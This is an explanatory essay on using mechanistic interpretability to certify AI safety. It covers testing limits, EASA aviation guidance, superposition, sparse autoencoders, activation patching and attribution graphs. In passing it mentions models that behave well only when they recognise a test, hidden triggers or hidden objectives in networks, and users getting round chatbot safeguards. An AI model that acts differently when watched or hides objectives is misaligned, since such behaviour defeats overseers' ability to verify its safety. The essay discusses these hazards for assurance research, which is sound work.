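# Mechanistic interpretability as an answer to demands for AI safety assurance

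## What is the demand for safety assurance, and how would interpretability answer it?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what computation the network performs. Several well-known computer scientists now say that developers should have to show that an advanced AI system is safe before releasing it, as aircraft makers must. Some supporters of mechanistic interpretability hope to use it to meet this demand. But some people who make the demand doubt that anyone can meet it for neural networks, because nobody knows in detail how a trained network arrives at its outputs.

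### What a trained network is

A neural network is a large calculation made of many small, similar ones. The input, such as a sentence or an image, enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), which means it multiplies each incoming number x by a weight w, adds the products and another weight b, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f. Units in the next layer do the same with the results, and so on until the last layer produces the output, for instance a probability for every word that might come next in a text. The numbers that the units produce are called activations, and they change with each input, whereas the weights are fixed after training.

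Engineers choose the layout of the layers, and training sets the weights. A training program starts with random weights and measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a batch of examples. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) attribute the success of neural networks to this procedure. The error changes smoothly as the weights change, so there is always a slope to follow, whereas a search through all possible programs in an ordinary programming language has no slope and far too many candidates.

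A neural network has no design document from which its behaviour follows. A reviewer of conventional flight software can ask which lines of code carry out which requirement. A network's developer can describe its layers and training, but the weights are not labelled with what they do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, describes such systems as "grown", Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. Developers can read every weight and activation, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain, but even they lack an account of what the numbers do.

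### Who asks for assurance, and how much

Russell has made much the same demand for several years. In a statement to the US Senate, he wrote that the onus "should be on developers to demonstrate rigorously to regulators" that their systems meet the standard. In Handelsblatt's interview *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that companies must prove their systems safe and beneficial, and he conceded that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy for an aeroplane. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its progress. Russell replied, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that slowing down is the wrong way to think about it. He wants a barrier that a system may pass only once its maker has demonstrated the necessary safety properties.

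According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Russell also compared the limit for failures at European nuclear plants, one in ten million per year, with the 60 or 70 percent chance of human extinction that some engineers at AI companies had given him in private. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". The figures are loose, since the division gives six or seven million and Koch reports the nuclear limit as one in a million. But the demand is clearly for society to set a threshold and for the developer to show that the risk lies below it.

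In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and Bengio, argue that AI may soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and should then face standards at least as strict. They want a quantitative guarantee built from three parts: a mathematical model of the world the system acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification within the model. A sound upper limit on the probability of harm would be enough, without proof that harm never happens.

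Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Omohundro, of the organisation Beneficial AI Research, argue that formal proof is the only route to controllable general AI, because a powerful and hostile AI would find any flaw that a proof has not excluded. In their view, evaluations that find nothing dangerous are necessary for safety but not sufficient.

People who ask for aircraft-grade assurance of AI are asking in part for something that aircraft software did not have either. Some equipment in civil aircraft must fail less often than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that certifiers customarily set this figure for aircraft software, accepted that nobody could prove the software met it, and approved the software on the strength of good development practice instead.

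### Why testing runs out

The obvious way to show that something rarely fails is to run it many times and count the failures. Suppose n independent trials all pass, and each had the same unknown probability p of failing. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, because if the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 percent. Showing with this confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours therefore takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

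| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free time, one copy on test | Failure-free time, 10,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 340,000 years | 34 years |

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion hours. At that rate, the expected wait for a single failure is ten billion hours, or over a million years, with one system on test, and 114 years with ten thousand. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't make testing practical, because the frequent faults show up first and the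 rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure record of one experimental program and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed to meet the target would alone take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by working out what an observer should believe after testing. Someone who knows nothing about a program beforehand and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should put the probability of its lasting another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore gives even odds of another thousand, and even odds of another billion require a billion hours already observed. Prior knowledge could make up for missing test hours, but it would have to supply nearly all the confidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that an observer who wants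 even odds of a million failure-free hours after only a thousand hours of testing must hold almost the same belief before testing begins.

This arithmetic is less restrictive for AI, because a developer can copy a network and run the copies in parallel. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini had acknowledged that cheap computing made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They wrote that the doubt then shifts to whether the test set-up is trustworthy and whether the outputs can be judged correctly. Both are serious worries for a language model, which answers open-ended requests from anyone.

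The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without incident. By the rule, its failure rate is very likely below three per million miles, but only in conditions like those of the test. Those conditions may change if other drivers get used to such cars and start to behave more aggressively around them. With AI models, the gap between testing and use can be much wider. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Somebody may have given a network a hidden trigger that no feasible amount of testing would set off. A system might also behave well only when it recognises a test, in which case more tests of the same kind add nothing. That last possibility was mostly theoretical when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*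 (2026) reports a warning in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, that testing before release is becoming harder because models are increasingly aware of being studied.

Confidence that testing cannot supply must come from elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini observe that other branches of engineering get it from well-tried design methods based on a theory that predicts how the product will behave, from simple designs, and from changing a trusted design only a little at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. Trained networks offer little basis for such confidence, because they are not simple and their makers did not design them to be easy to check. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler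 argued that formal verification of conventional flight systems is tractable only when the system's design lends itself to it.

### The interpretability reply

One response is to stop using neural networks wherever safety is critical. Another is to reverse-engineer the network after training to understand how it works. The interpretability reply is a five-step argument that this second approach could make deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) certifiable.

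1. **Assurance needs understanding.** Testing cannot reach failures that are very rare, or that occur only outside the test, so confidence has to come from knowing how the system works.
2. **A trained network has an internal organisation that people can recover.** Training does not leave an undifferentiated mass of numbers. It leaves parts, with functions that a person or a program can identify.
3. **The recovery can become complete and checkable.** An account of the network can cover everything that matters for the behaviour in question, and others can test whether it is right.
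4. **The account can support a safety claim.** From it one can derive a bound on risk, or the conclusion that some particular danger is absent.
5. **All this can happen in time.** The methods will work on the strongest models, and soon enough to affect decisions about them.

A person can accept some of the five steps and reject others, but the reply answers the demand for safety assurance only if all five hold. If one fails, interpretability might still have other uses.

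The first step has a gap, because showing that testing is not enough does not show that looking inside is enough. In the older literature on software, Butler and Finelli considered both questions. Engineers of their day hoped to reach extreme reliability by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Two versions that each fail once in ten thousand runs would fail together once in a hundred million, provided that they fail independently. But no feasible experiment can establish independence at such rates, so this approach also requires an impossible amount of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that interpretability might allow a similar calculation inside a single network, by breaking it into components whose failure rates combine. The same question would then arise about whether the components fail independently.

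Tegmark and Omohundro are optimistic about the second and third steps. They think language models can be broken down into recurring parts, and they suggest a fair test of recovery in which a network is trained on, say, unsorted and sorted lists, and researchers who have only the network try to extract the sorting algorithm it uses. Yet they also call the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy formal verification. They propose to let a network discover the algorithm, have automated interpretability tools translate it into ordinary code, prove the code safe and run it in place of the network. A version of the reply that certifies the network itself has to meet a higher standard.

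The fourth step is the one most directly criticised. Dalrymple and colleagues treat the extraction of an interpretable policy, meaning the rule by which a system picks its actions, as a possible alternative to their own programme, but they expect that it may be harder. A policy that plays chess well is much longer than the rules of chess, which fit on a page, so it could be easier to model the world and check each action against the model than to understand the player. They conclude that interpretability is useful but gives weaker assurance than formal verification. Others doubt that any method would succeed. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) contends that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible, and cites the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that a proof about a real machine might lose its relevance with the next revision of physics. Every safety claim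 about a bridge or a reactor also rests on current physics, so the objection would undermine those claims too if it applied to all assurance. It does count against the absolute certainty that Tegmark and Omohundro ask for, but much less against a bound on risk under stated assumptions. Such bounds can also be unreliable. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that expensive analyses in support of very low accident rates have often turned out wrong.

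The fifth step depends on how fast AI advances. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) describes the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano leads, as working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's safety methods fail. Christiano expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two, as AI takes over AI research, and thinks the world should probably slow down now. If he is right about the pace, the reply could come too late even if the first four steps are all true, unless a slowdown allowed enough time.

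## What would an explanation have to provide before a certifier could use it?

The argument for using interpretability in safety assurance starts from the claim that assurance requires understanding. A certifier needs to understand the system at the design level, which means knowing which parts produce which behaviour and why, well enough to predict failures and the effects of changes. These are separate abilities, and an explanation can provide some without the others.

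An example makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose a light aircraft has a camera in its nose. A neural network takes each image and returns the positions of the runway's four corners, or reports that no runway is in view. Ordinary software uses the corners to work out whether the aircraft is on the right path and shows the result to the pilot. The example is invented, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes a visual landing guidance system among the use cases in its machine learning guidance.

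### Seven requirements

Certifiers of conventional flight software expect to trace each written requirement to the code that fulfils it. The runway detector might be required to report no runway when the camera image shows only a taxiway. To trace this requirement, researchers would have to find the circuit responsible, meaning the connected components that together do this part of the computation. They might find a group of units that responds to the painted stripes at the start of a runway. If disabling the group makes the network report taxiways as runways but leaves its other behaviour unchanged, they have good evidence that the group fulfils the requirement.

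A certifier also wants to know that the system contains no unintended function. The runway detector might have learned to rely on the hangars that stand beside most runways in its training images, or somebody might have planted a trigger in it. To rule this out, researchers have to start from the network's parts instead of the requirements, and account for everything that can affect the output. This is much harder than tracing, since finding ten legitimate circuits does not rule out others that are unintended. An explanation that reproduces the network's answers on 99.9 percent of ordinary images could still leave out a mechanism that acts on one image in a hundred thousand.

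Safety engineers list how each part can fail and trace each failure's effect on the aircraft. For a network, they would need to know which inputs make each circuit give a wrong result and how that result affects the rest of the network. Researchers might discover that when snow hides the runway's stripes, a runway detector relies only on long parallel edges and could therefore mistake a straight road for a runway. A useful explanation would reveal such failures before anyone had seen them, and engineers could then confirm them with test images.

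Test results are weak evidence of how a network will behave in conditions unlike those tested, so a certifier would want an explanation that helps predict its behaviour there. Suppose the network learned from runways bordered by grass, and an operator wants to use it in the desert. If the network finds the sides of a runway by the contrast between grey and green, it will probably fail on sand. If it uses the painted edge lines, it may well work. Researchers who know which cue it uses can predict the result before the first desert flight, which could then show that the prediction was wrong.

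Modifications raise a similar problem. If the developers retrain the detector to recognise a runway that is partly closed for repairs, somebody has to work out what else has changed. Training adjusts all the weights together, so an explanation of the old version may not fit the new one. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, a forum essay, proposes that the field should aim at "debuggability". Researchers would trace a failure to a specific mechanism, change that mechanism with predictable results, and certify that the change preserves the desired behaviour within a bounded domain, with each stage requiring more understanding than the one before.

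The certifier did not build the network and has reason to be wary of an account from the company that did, so an outsider must be able to check the explanation. It must be precise enough for a second team, given the weights, to repeat the interventions and try to refute it.

Finally, a certifier needs a number for the remaining risk, such as the chance per approach that the system shows a runway where there is none. Suppose this happens only when the stripe circuit responds to something other than stripes and a second circuit, which checks the outline, also fails. If each circuit fails in one approach in a thousand, and they fail independently, both fail in one approach in a million. But if a low sun makes both fail together in one approach in ten thousand, the risk is about a hundred times higher. To tell which figure is right, researchers would need more than a diagram of the two circuits.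 They would also have to know how often each triggering condition occurs and whether the failures share a cause. Two circuits trained on the same images seem even less likely to fail independently than the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli considered.

### How aviation regulators treat explanation

EASA set out its approach to learned components in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 to prepare for later rules. It asks developers for "learning assurance", which it defines as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The aim is to open the black box "as much as practicable". The resulting model must meet its requirements, be robust, and work on data outside its training set. Much of the assurance work concerns the training data and the model's measured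 performance.

EASA treats explainability as a separate matter and divides it by audience. A pilot needs a short, timely account of an output. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators want detailed insight into how the model works inside, and EASA lists three goals that explanations for them should support:

- a stronger link between inputs and outputs
- the detection of bias that remains after training
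- the absence of unintended behaviours.

So EASA already asks for something close to the second of the seven requirements. But it reverses the order of the interpretability reply, because it holds that learning assurance has to establish confidence in the model before explainability is practical. EASA also acknowledges that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a complex model, such as a neural network, transparent enough.

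EASA deals with this gap partly by limiting what learned components may do. Aviation authorities grade components by how serious a failure would be, and under Issue 02 EASA will at first accept no learned component in the top two grades, A and B. It cites limited operating experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives at those grades. For components it does accept, EASA asks developers to reduce any remaining risk that comes from not fully understanding the component's inner workings.

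Issue 02 also covers changes, for which EASA relies more on renewed checking than on prediction. If a developer takes a model approved for one airport to another, EASA expects new work on the operating conditions, the data and the model's ability to generalise. If the developer gives the model a new task, such as detecting drones instead of aircraft, nearly all the objectives apply again. When a component has to meet a stricter grade than before, EASA lets developers fill gaps in its development records by reverse engineering. EASA therefore accepts the principle of recovering evidence after the fact, although recovering a missing record is a far smaller task than recovering a network's algorithm.

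EASA followed the guidance with proposed rules in November 2025, publishing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes these as the first part of a two-stage proposal. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The new issue adds systems that learn by trial and error, systems that reason from explicit rules, and advanced automation whose human user may be remote or absent.

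According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system and aims to keep the uncertainty bounded and managed. Developers declare the conditions the system is built to handle, and EASA treats this declaration as a "proxy" for traceability. A certifier of the runway detector would then know, for example, that an output occurred in daylight and above the agreed minimum visibility, but not which part of the network produced it or why. The essay compares learning assurance, which focuses on training data and performance on new cases, to checking that a student has studied the right material and can solve new problems, rather than reading the student's brain.

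SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are also preparing a joint standard for developing and approving aircraft equipment that uses machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August 2025. The committee's slides for a meeting with the US regulator that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists its recent documents and research on AI but does not mention the standard.

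### Audits that look inside

Some researchers want to base audits on a model's internal mechanisms. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that such audits must satisfy eight requirements, which range from defining a safety property to checking a repair. In the process it describes, experts in the field where the system will be used define the safety properties. Technical auditors locate the relevant circuits and validate them, then translate their explanations into the experts' terms and estimate how much the explanations cover. If the developer corrects a fault, the auditors verify that the correction lasts and check it for side effects.

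For the runway detector, pilots and airworthiness engineers might define the property "never shows a taxiway as a runway". The auditors would find the stripe circuit, test it, and report how often it accounts for the network's decision. After a repair, they would check that further training does not bring the fault back and that the detector still finds real runways.

According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. One is automated circuit localisation at scale. A team might manage without automation on a small runway detector, but hardly on a large language model. The other is faithful translation into the experts' concepts, with measured coverage, which could be a problem even for a small network. Auditors might label a group of units "the stripe circuit" when it responds to any repeated bright bars, including those of a pedestrian crossing, and an engineer who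 trusted the label would miss that failure mode. Coverage also does not measure risk. If a circuit explains 95 percent of decisions, the other 5 percent might all be harmless, or they might include every dangerous one.

In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose making interpretability the technical basis of private governance. Auditors, certification bodies, insurers and corporate buyers would demand evidence about a model's internal mechanisms, in addition to whatever regulators require. Auditors could use a tamper-proof log to trace a decision back to the circuits behind it. Certifiers could repeat a standard set of interventions on each new version to check whether its circuits still behave the same way. Insurers could examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are, and buyers could require traceable decisions in their contracts.

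Sengupta and colleagues' plan requires developers to build models with separable modules, sparse activity, limits on how many unrelated features one unit may encode, and built-in points for recording and intervention. They accept that these constraints would reduce raw capacity somewhat. Such a model would be easier to certify, but the plan does little for networks already trained in the usual way, which are the ones that interpretability is supposed to make certifiable.

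Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic methods need scarce experts and a great deal of computing, and do not yet scale to the largest models. More than one explanation may also fit the same behaviour. They warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling story about a model persuades an auditor even though it fails under scrutiny. Theirs is a position paper, and they suggest pilot audits on medium-sized open models as the next step. An insurer would also need a number for the remaining risk, because measures of a circuit's robustness do not by themselves show how often claims will arise.

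### Assurance without knowledge of the mechanism

A sceptic can reply that certifiers approve systems, and that a system can be safe even if no one understands one of its parts. The designers of the runway detector could contain it by letting it draw on a display but never move the controls. They could add redundancy with ordinary software that compares the reported runway with a navigation database and the aircraft's satellite position, and blanks the display if they disagree. They could also build an operating record by running the detector on many flights without showing its output to the pilot. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 allows for evidence from such "shadow operations".

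This case is strong because satellite positioning and a camera fail for mostly different reasons, so their independence is easier to believe than that of two circuits in one network. EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may not need to be qualified if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The world model and verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues want would be a far more ambitious check of the same kind.

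| Requirement | What containment, redundancy and operating record supply |
|---|---|
| Tracing requirements to parts | A trace to the network as a whole, but nothing inside it |
| No unintended function | Unmet, though the check may block the effects |
| Failure modes and effects | The effects of wrong outputs, without their internal causes |
| Behaviour under changed conditions | Unmet outside the conditions on record |
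| Effect of a modification | Unmet, since a new version needs a new record |
| Checking by an outsider | Met for the check and the records |
| A number for remaining risk | Met if the check fails independently, or the record is long enough |

For the runway detector, a certifier could reasonably accept these gaps, because the pilot can ignore the display and another instrument can check four points on an image. The gaps are harder to accept in general-purpose AI, because no independent instrument can check whether a long program or a business plan written by a language model is sound and free of hidden aims.

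*Position* (2026), a paper on what behavioural evidence can establish, accepts that such evidence is often adequate for narrow properties of moderate consequence, such as demographic bias or robustness to specified disturbances. But it argues that behavioural evidence cannot verify the absence of hidden objectives, which laws and other governance instruments increasingly presume someone can show. Containment could still keep a system that may have hidden objectives safe, if its limits hold whatever the system attempts. As developers give the system more freedom to act, fewer such limits remain, and the safety claim depends more on knowing that it has no harmful objective. The first step of the interpretability reply is therefore too broad as a claim about all assurance, but plausible for powerful systems that act freely and whose outputs nobody can check independently.

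## How is a trained network reverse-engineered?

The second step of the interpretability reply is that training leaves a network with parts whose functions people can identify. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers look for these parts. They split the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test the hypothesis. If the test fails, they revise the hypothesis or split the network differently.

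### Why single neurons are poor units

The obvious place to start is with neurons, the units that make up each layer. This works well in the early layers of some image networks, because a single neuron may respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied one possible reason. It treats a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a feature (a property of the input) as a direction in that space. Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

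Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the network must keep track of whether an image contains a dog, a car or a tree. It can give each property a direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

dog = (1, 0)  car = (−0.5, 0.87)  tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

An image with only a dog sets the two activations to 1 and 0. To measure how much of each property is present, the next layer multiplies the activations by that property's coordinates and adds the results. This gives 1 for dog, −0.5 for car and −0.5 for tree. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, giving the correct reading of 1, 0, 0. But neither neuron stands for a single property. The first is positive for dogs and negative for both cars and trees, while the second is zero for dogs and differs between cars and trees.

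The scheme fails when properties occur together. If the image contains a dog and a car, each reading is 0.5 instead of 1, and if it contains all three properties, the directions cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If the three properties appear independently, two or more coincide in about one image in 140 when each appears in 5 percent of images, but in half of all images when each appears in half.

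Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

h = Wx  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction given to one feature, and Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features stored depended on sparsity. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement is the triangle of the dog, the car and the tree. Without the ReLU, the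 network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

A layer in a real language model has thousands of dimensions, and the number of directions nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This leaves plenty of room for superposition, though Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Neurons can also respond to a mixture of things without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that this happens when features lie at right angles to each other but not along the axes of the neurons, and even in networks with capacity to spare. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

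Whatever the cause, researchers have to look for directions as well as examine individual neurons. If there is superposition, they also need a method that can find more directions than there are neurons, which rules out standard statistical techniques such as principal component analysis.

### Finding and describing features

The most common method for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It takes a list of activations x and computes

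f = ReLU(Ex + b)  x̂ = Df + c

The matrix E and the numbers b determine how active each feature is, and f lists these activities. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activity, then adds the products and the constants c to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original activations. The dictionary has many more features than the layer has neurons. In one experiment, *RAVEL* (2024) used 16,384 features for 4,096 activations of Llama 2, a language model from Meta.

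Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The reconstruction term is the squared difference between the real and the rebuilt activations, so it penalises lost information. The sparsity term penalises the total activity of the features, and λ sets its weight. If λ were zero, an autoencoder with a large dictionary could copy the activations perfectly using an arbitrary mixture of directions, and nobody would learn anything from it. Raising λ leaves fewer active features per input, which are usually easier to interpret, but it makes the reconstruction worse. *RAVEL* points out that a larger reconstruction error makes the method less faithful to the network under study.

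In the triangle example, the sparsity term would favour the correct dictionary, which has the directions for dog, car and tree. That dictionary can describe an image of a car with one active feature, whereas a dictionary with the two neurons' own axes needs two.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application of the method to language models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues refined the method in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They kept only the k most active features for each input, which lets researchers set the sparsity directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it. Sparse autoencoders remain in use in 2026, for example in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

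The resulting dictionary depends partly on the researchers' choices. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one. An auditor who searched only a dictionary built from general text might conclude that the model had no such feature.

Once researchers have a feature, they must work out what it stands for. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the two usual methods, collecting the inputs that activate the feature most strongly or changing its activity and observing the effect on the output. Collecting inputs is easy but can mislead, since people are good at seeing patterns. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a 2021 finding that the top inputs for random directions look coherent about as often as those for trained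 neurons.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test a description by interfering with parts of the network while it runs. In language models, these are usually parts of a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and similar systems. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a list of activations for each. Parts called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Layers of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) sit between the attention heads and process each token's list separately.

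The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers set a component's activity to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and see whether the network can still do the task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, because zero has no special meaning for most components. Either method can show that a component matters without showing what it does. If ablating a component stops a model from completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the component might store the location of the Colosseum, but it might also detect that the sentence is in English.

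Activation patching separates these possibilities by replacing a component's activity with its activity on a different input:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
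5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, so a component that handles only the language or the type of question has the same activity in both, and patching it changes nothing. If patching a component causes a large shift towards "Paris", this suggests that the component deals with the landmark or recalls its location. To find where the model represents the language, researchers could pair the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation.

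Patching can run in two directions. In noising, researchers copy activations from an altered prompt into a run that would otherwise succeed, to find out which components the model needs for the behaviour. In denoising, they copy activations from the successful run into the altered one, to find out which are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two can give different answers, depending on how components work together:

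| How components A and B combine | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| The output needs both | The behaviour breaks | No change |
| Either is enough | No change | The behaviour returns |

Components that can substitute for each other are a problem for safety work. Researchers have found backup attention heads that do little until another head fails and then take over much of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. An auditor who ablated the main head would see only the remaining 30 percent and could underestimate the head's importance.

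To confirm a whole circuit, researchers corrupt the activations of everything outside it and check that the model still behaves the same way. The result holds only for the kinds of prompts they tried. It can also depend on how they alter the prompts and measure the output, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found.

Patching is still a standard tool in 2026. *reward-lens* (2026) applies it to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. These models are trained on pairs of better and worse answers, so researchers don't have to invent the second prompt. *reward-lens* uses noising by default and advises caution with zero ablation, which puts the network into states it would never reach in normal use.

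### Linking features into circuits

Patching shows which components matter, but testing millions of features this way would be slow, and researchers also want to know how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) introduced a method for tracing these links and applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

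Their method uses transcoders, which predict the activations that come out of an MLP from those that go in, and can therefore take the MLP's place. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a large dictionary of sparse features, and its training balances prediction error against the number of active features. An autoencoder, however, rebuilds a set of activations from those same activations, so it describes what the network represents at one point but not how the next layer uses it. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones.

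Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. Their largest one for the 18-layer model had ten million features and chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. Explaining the answer to a single prompt requires a closer match, so they record the difference between the transcoder's predictions and the MLPs' real outputs and add it back as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine the tokens that each head copies from, at their values in the original model. The replacement model then gives exactly the original output, but only because of these corrections.

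From this model, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph. It has a node for each active feature, each input token, each error term and each likely output. The strength of the link from a feature s to a later feature t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activity of s and w is the weight of the connection between them in the replacement model. Since the attention patterns are fixed and the transcoder bypasses the MLPs, the links into a feature add up exactly to its input. Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of links. A pruning program removes the nodes with least influence on the output, and typically cuts their number to a tenth at the cost of about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.

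The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Grouping is necessary because the dictionary often divides a concept more finely than people would. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active for all twelve.

Their graph for the sum 36 + 59 shows several paths. On one path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for sums that end in 5. Other paths estimate the rough size of the sum, and the results combine to give 95. The researchers tested this in the real model by reversing the activity of the features for "ends in 6". The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But when they reversed the features for "ends in 9", it answered 91, though by the same logic it should have answered 92. Labelling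 features was also error-prone, even for arithmetic. Working only from examples of text, the researchers had first labelled the feature for 6 plus 9 as "the sum ends in 5".

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original model through different steps, so the tests have to be run on the original. Error terms also limit the graph, because they have outgoing links but no incoming ones, and a path traced back to one ends there. In one case, a user scrambled the letters of a request for malware, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what led to the refusal.

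Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, its graphs also don't explain how those patterns arise. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that information flowed from the correct option to the answer, but not how the model had picked out that option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns as well. Outside researchers can draw attribution graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source package on PyPI that works on any model for which someone has trained transcoders.

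### A network explained almost completely

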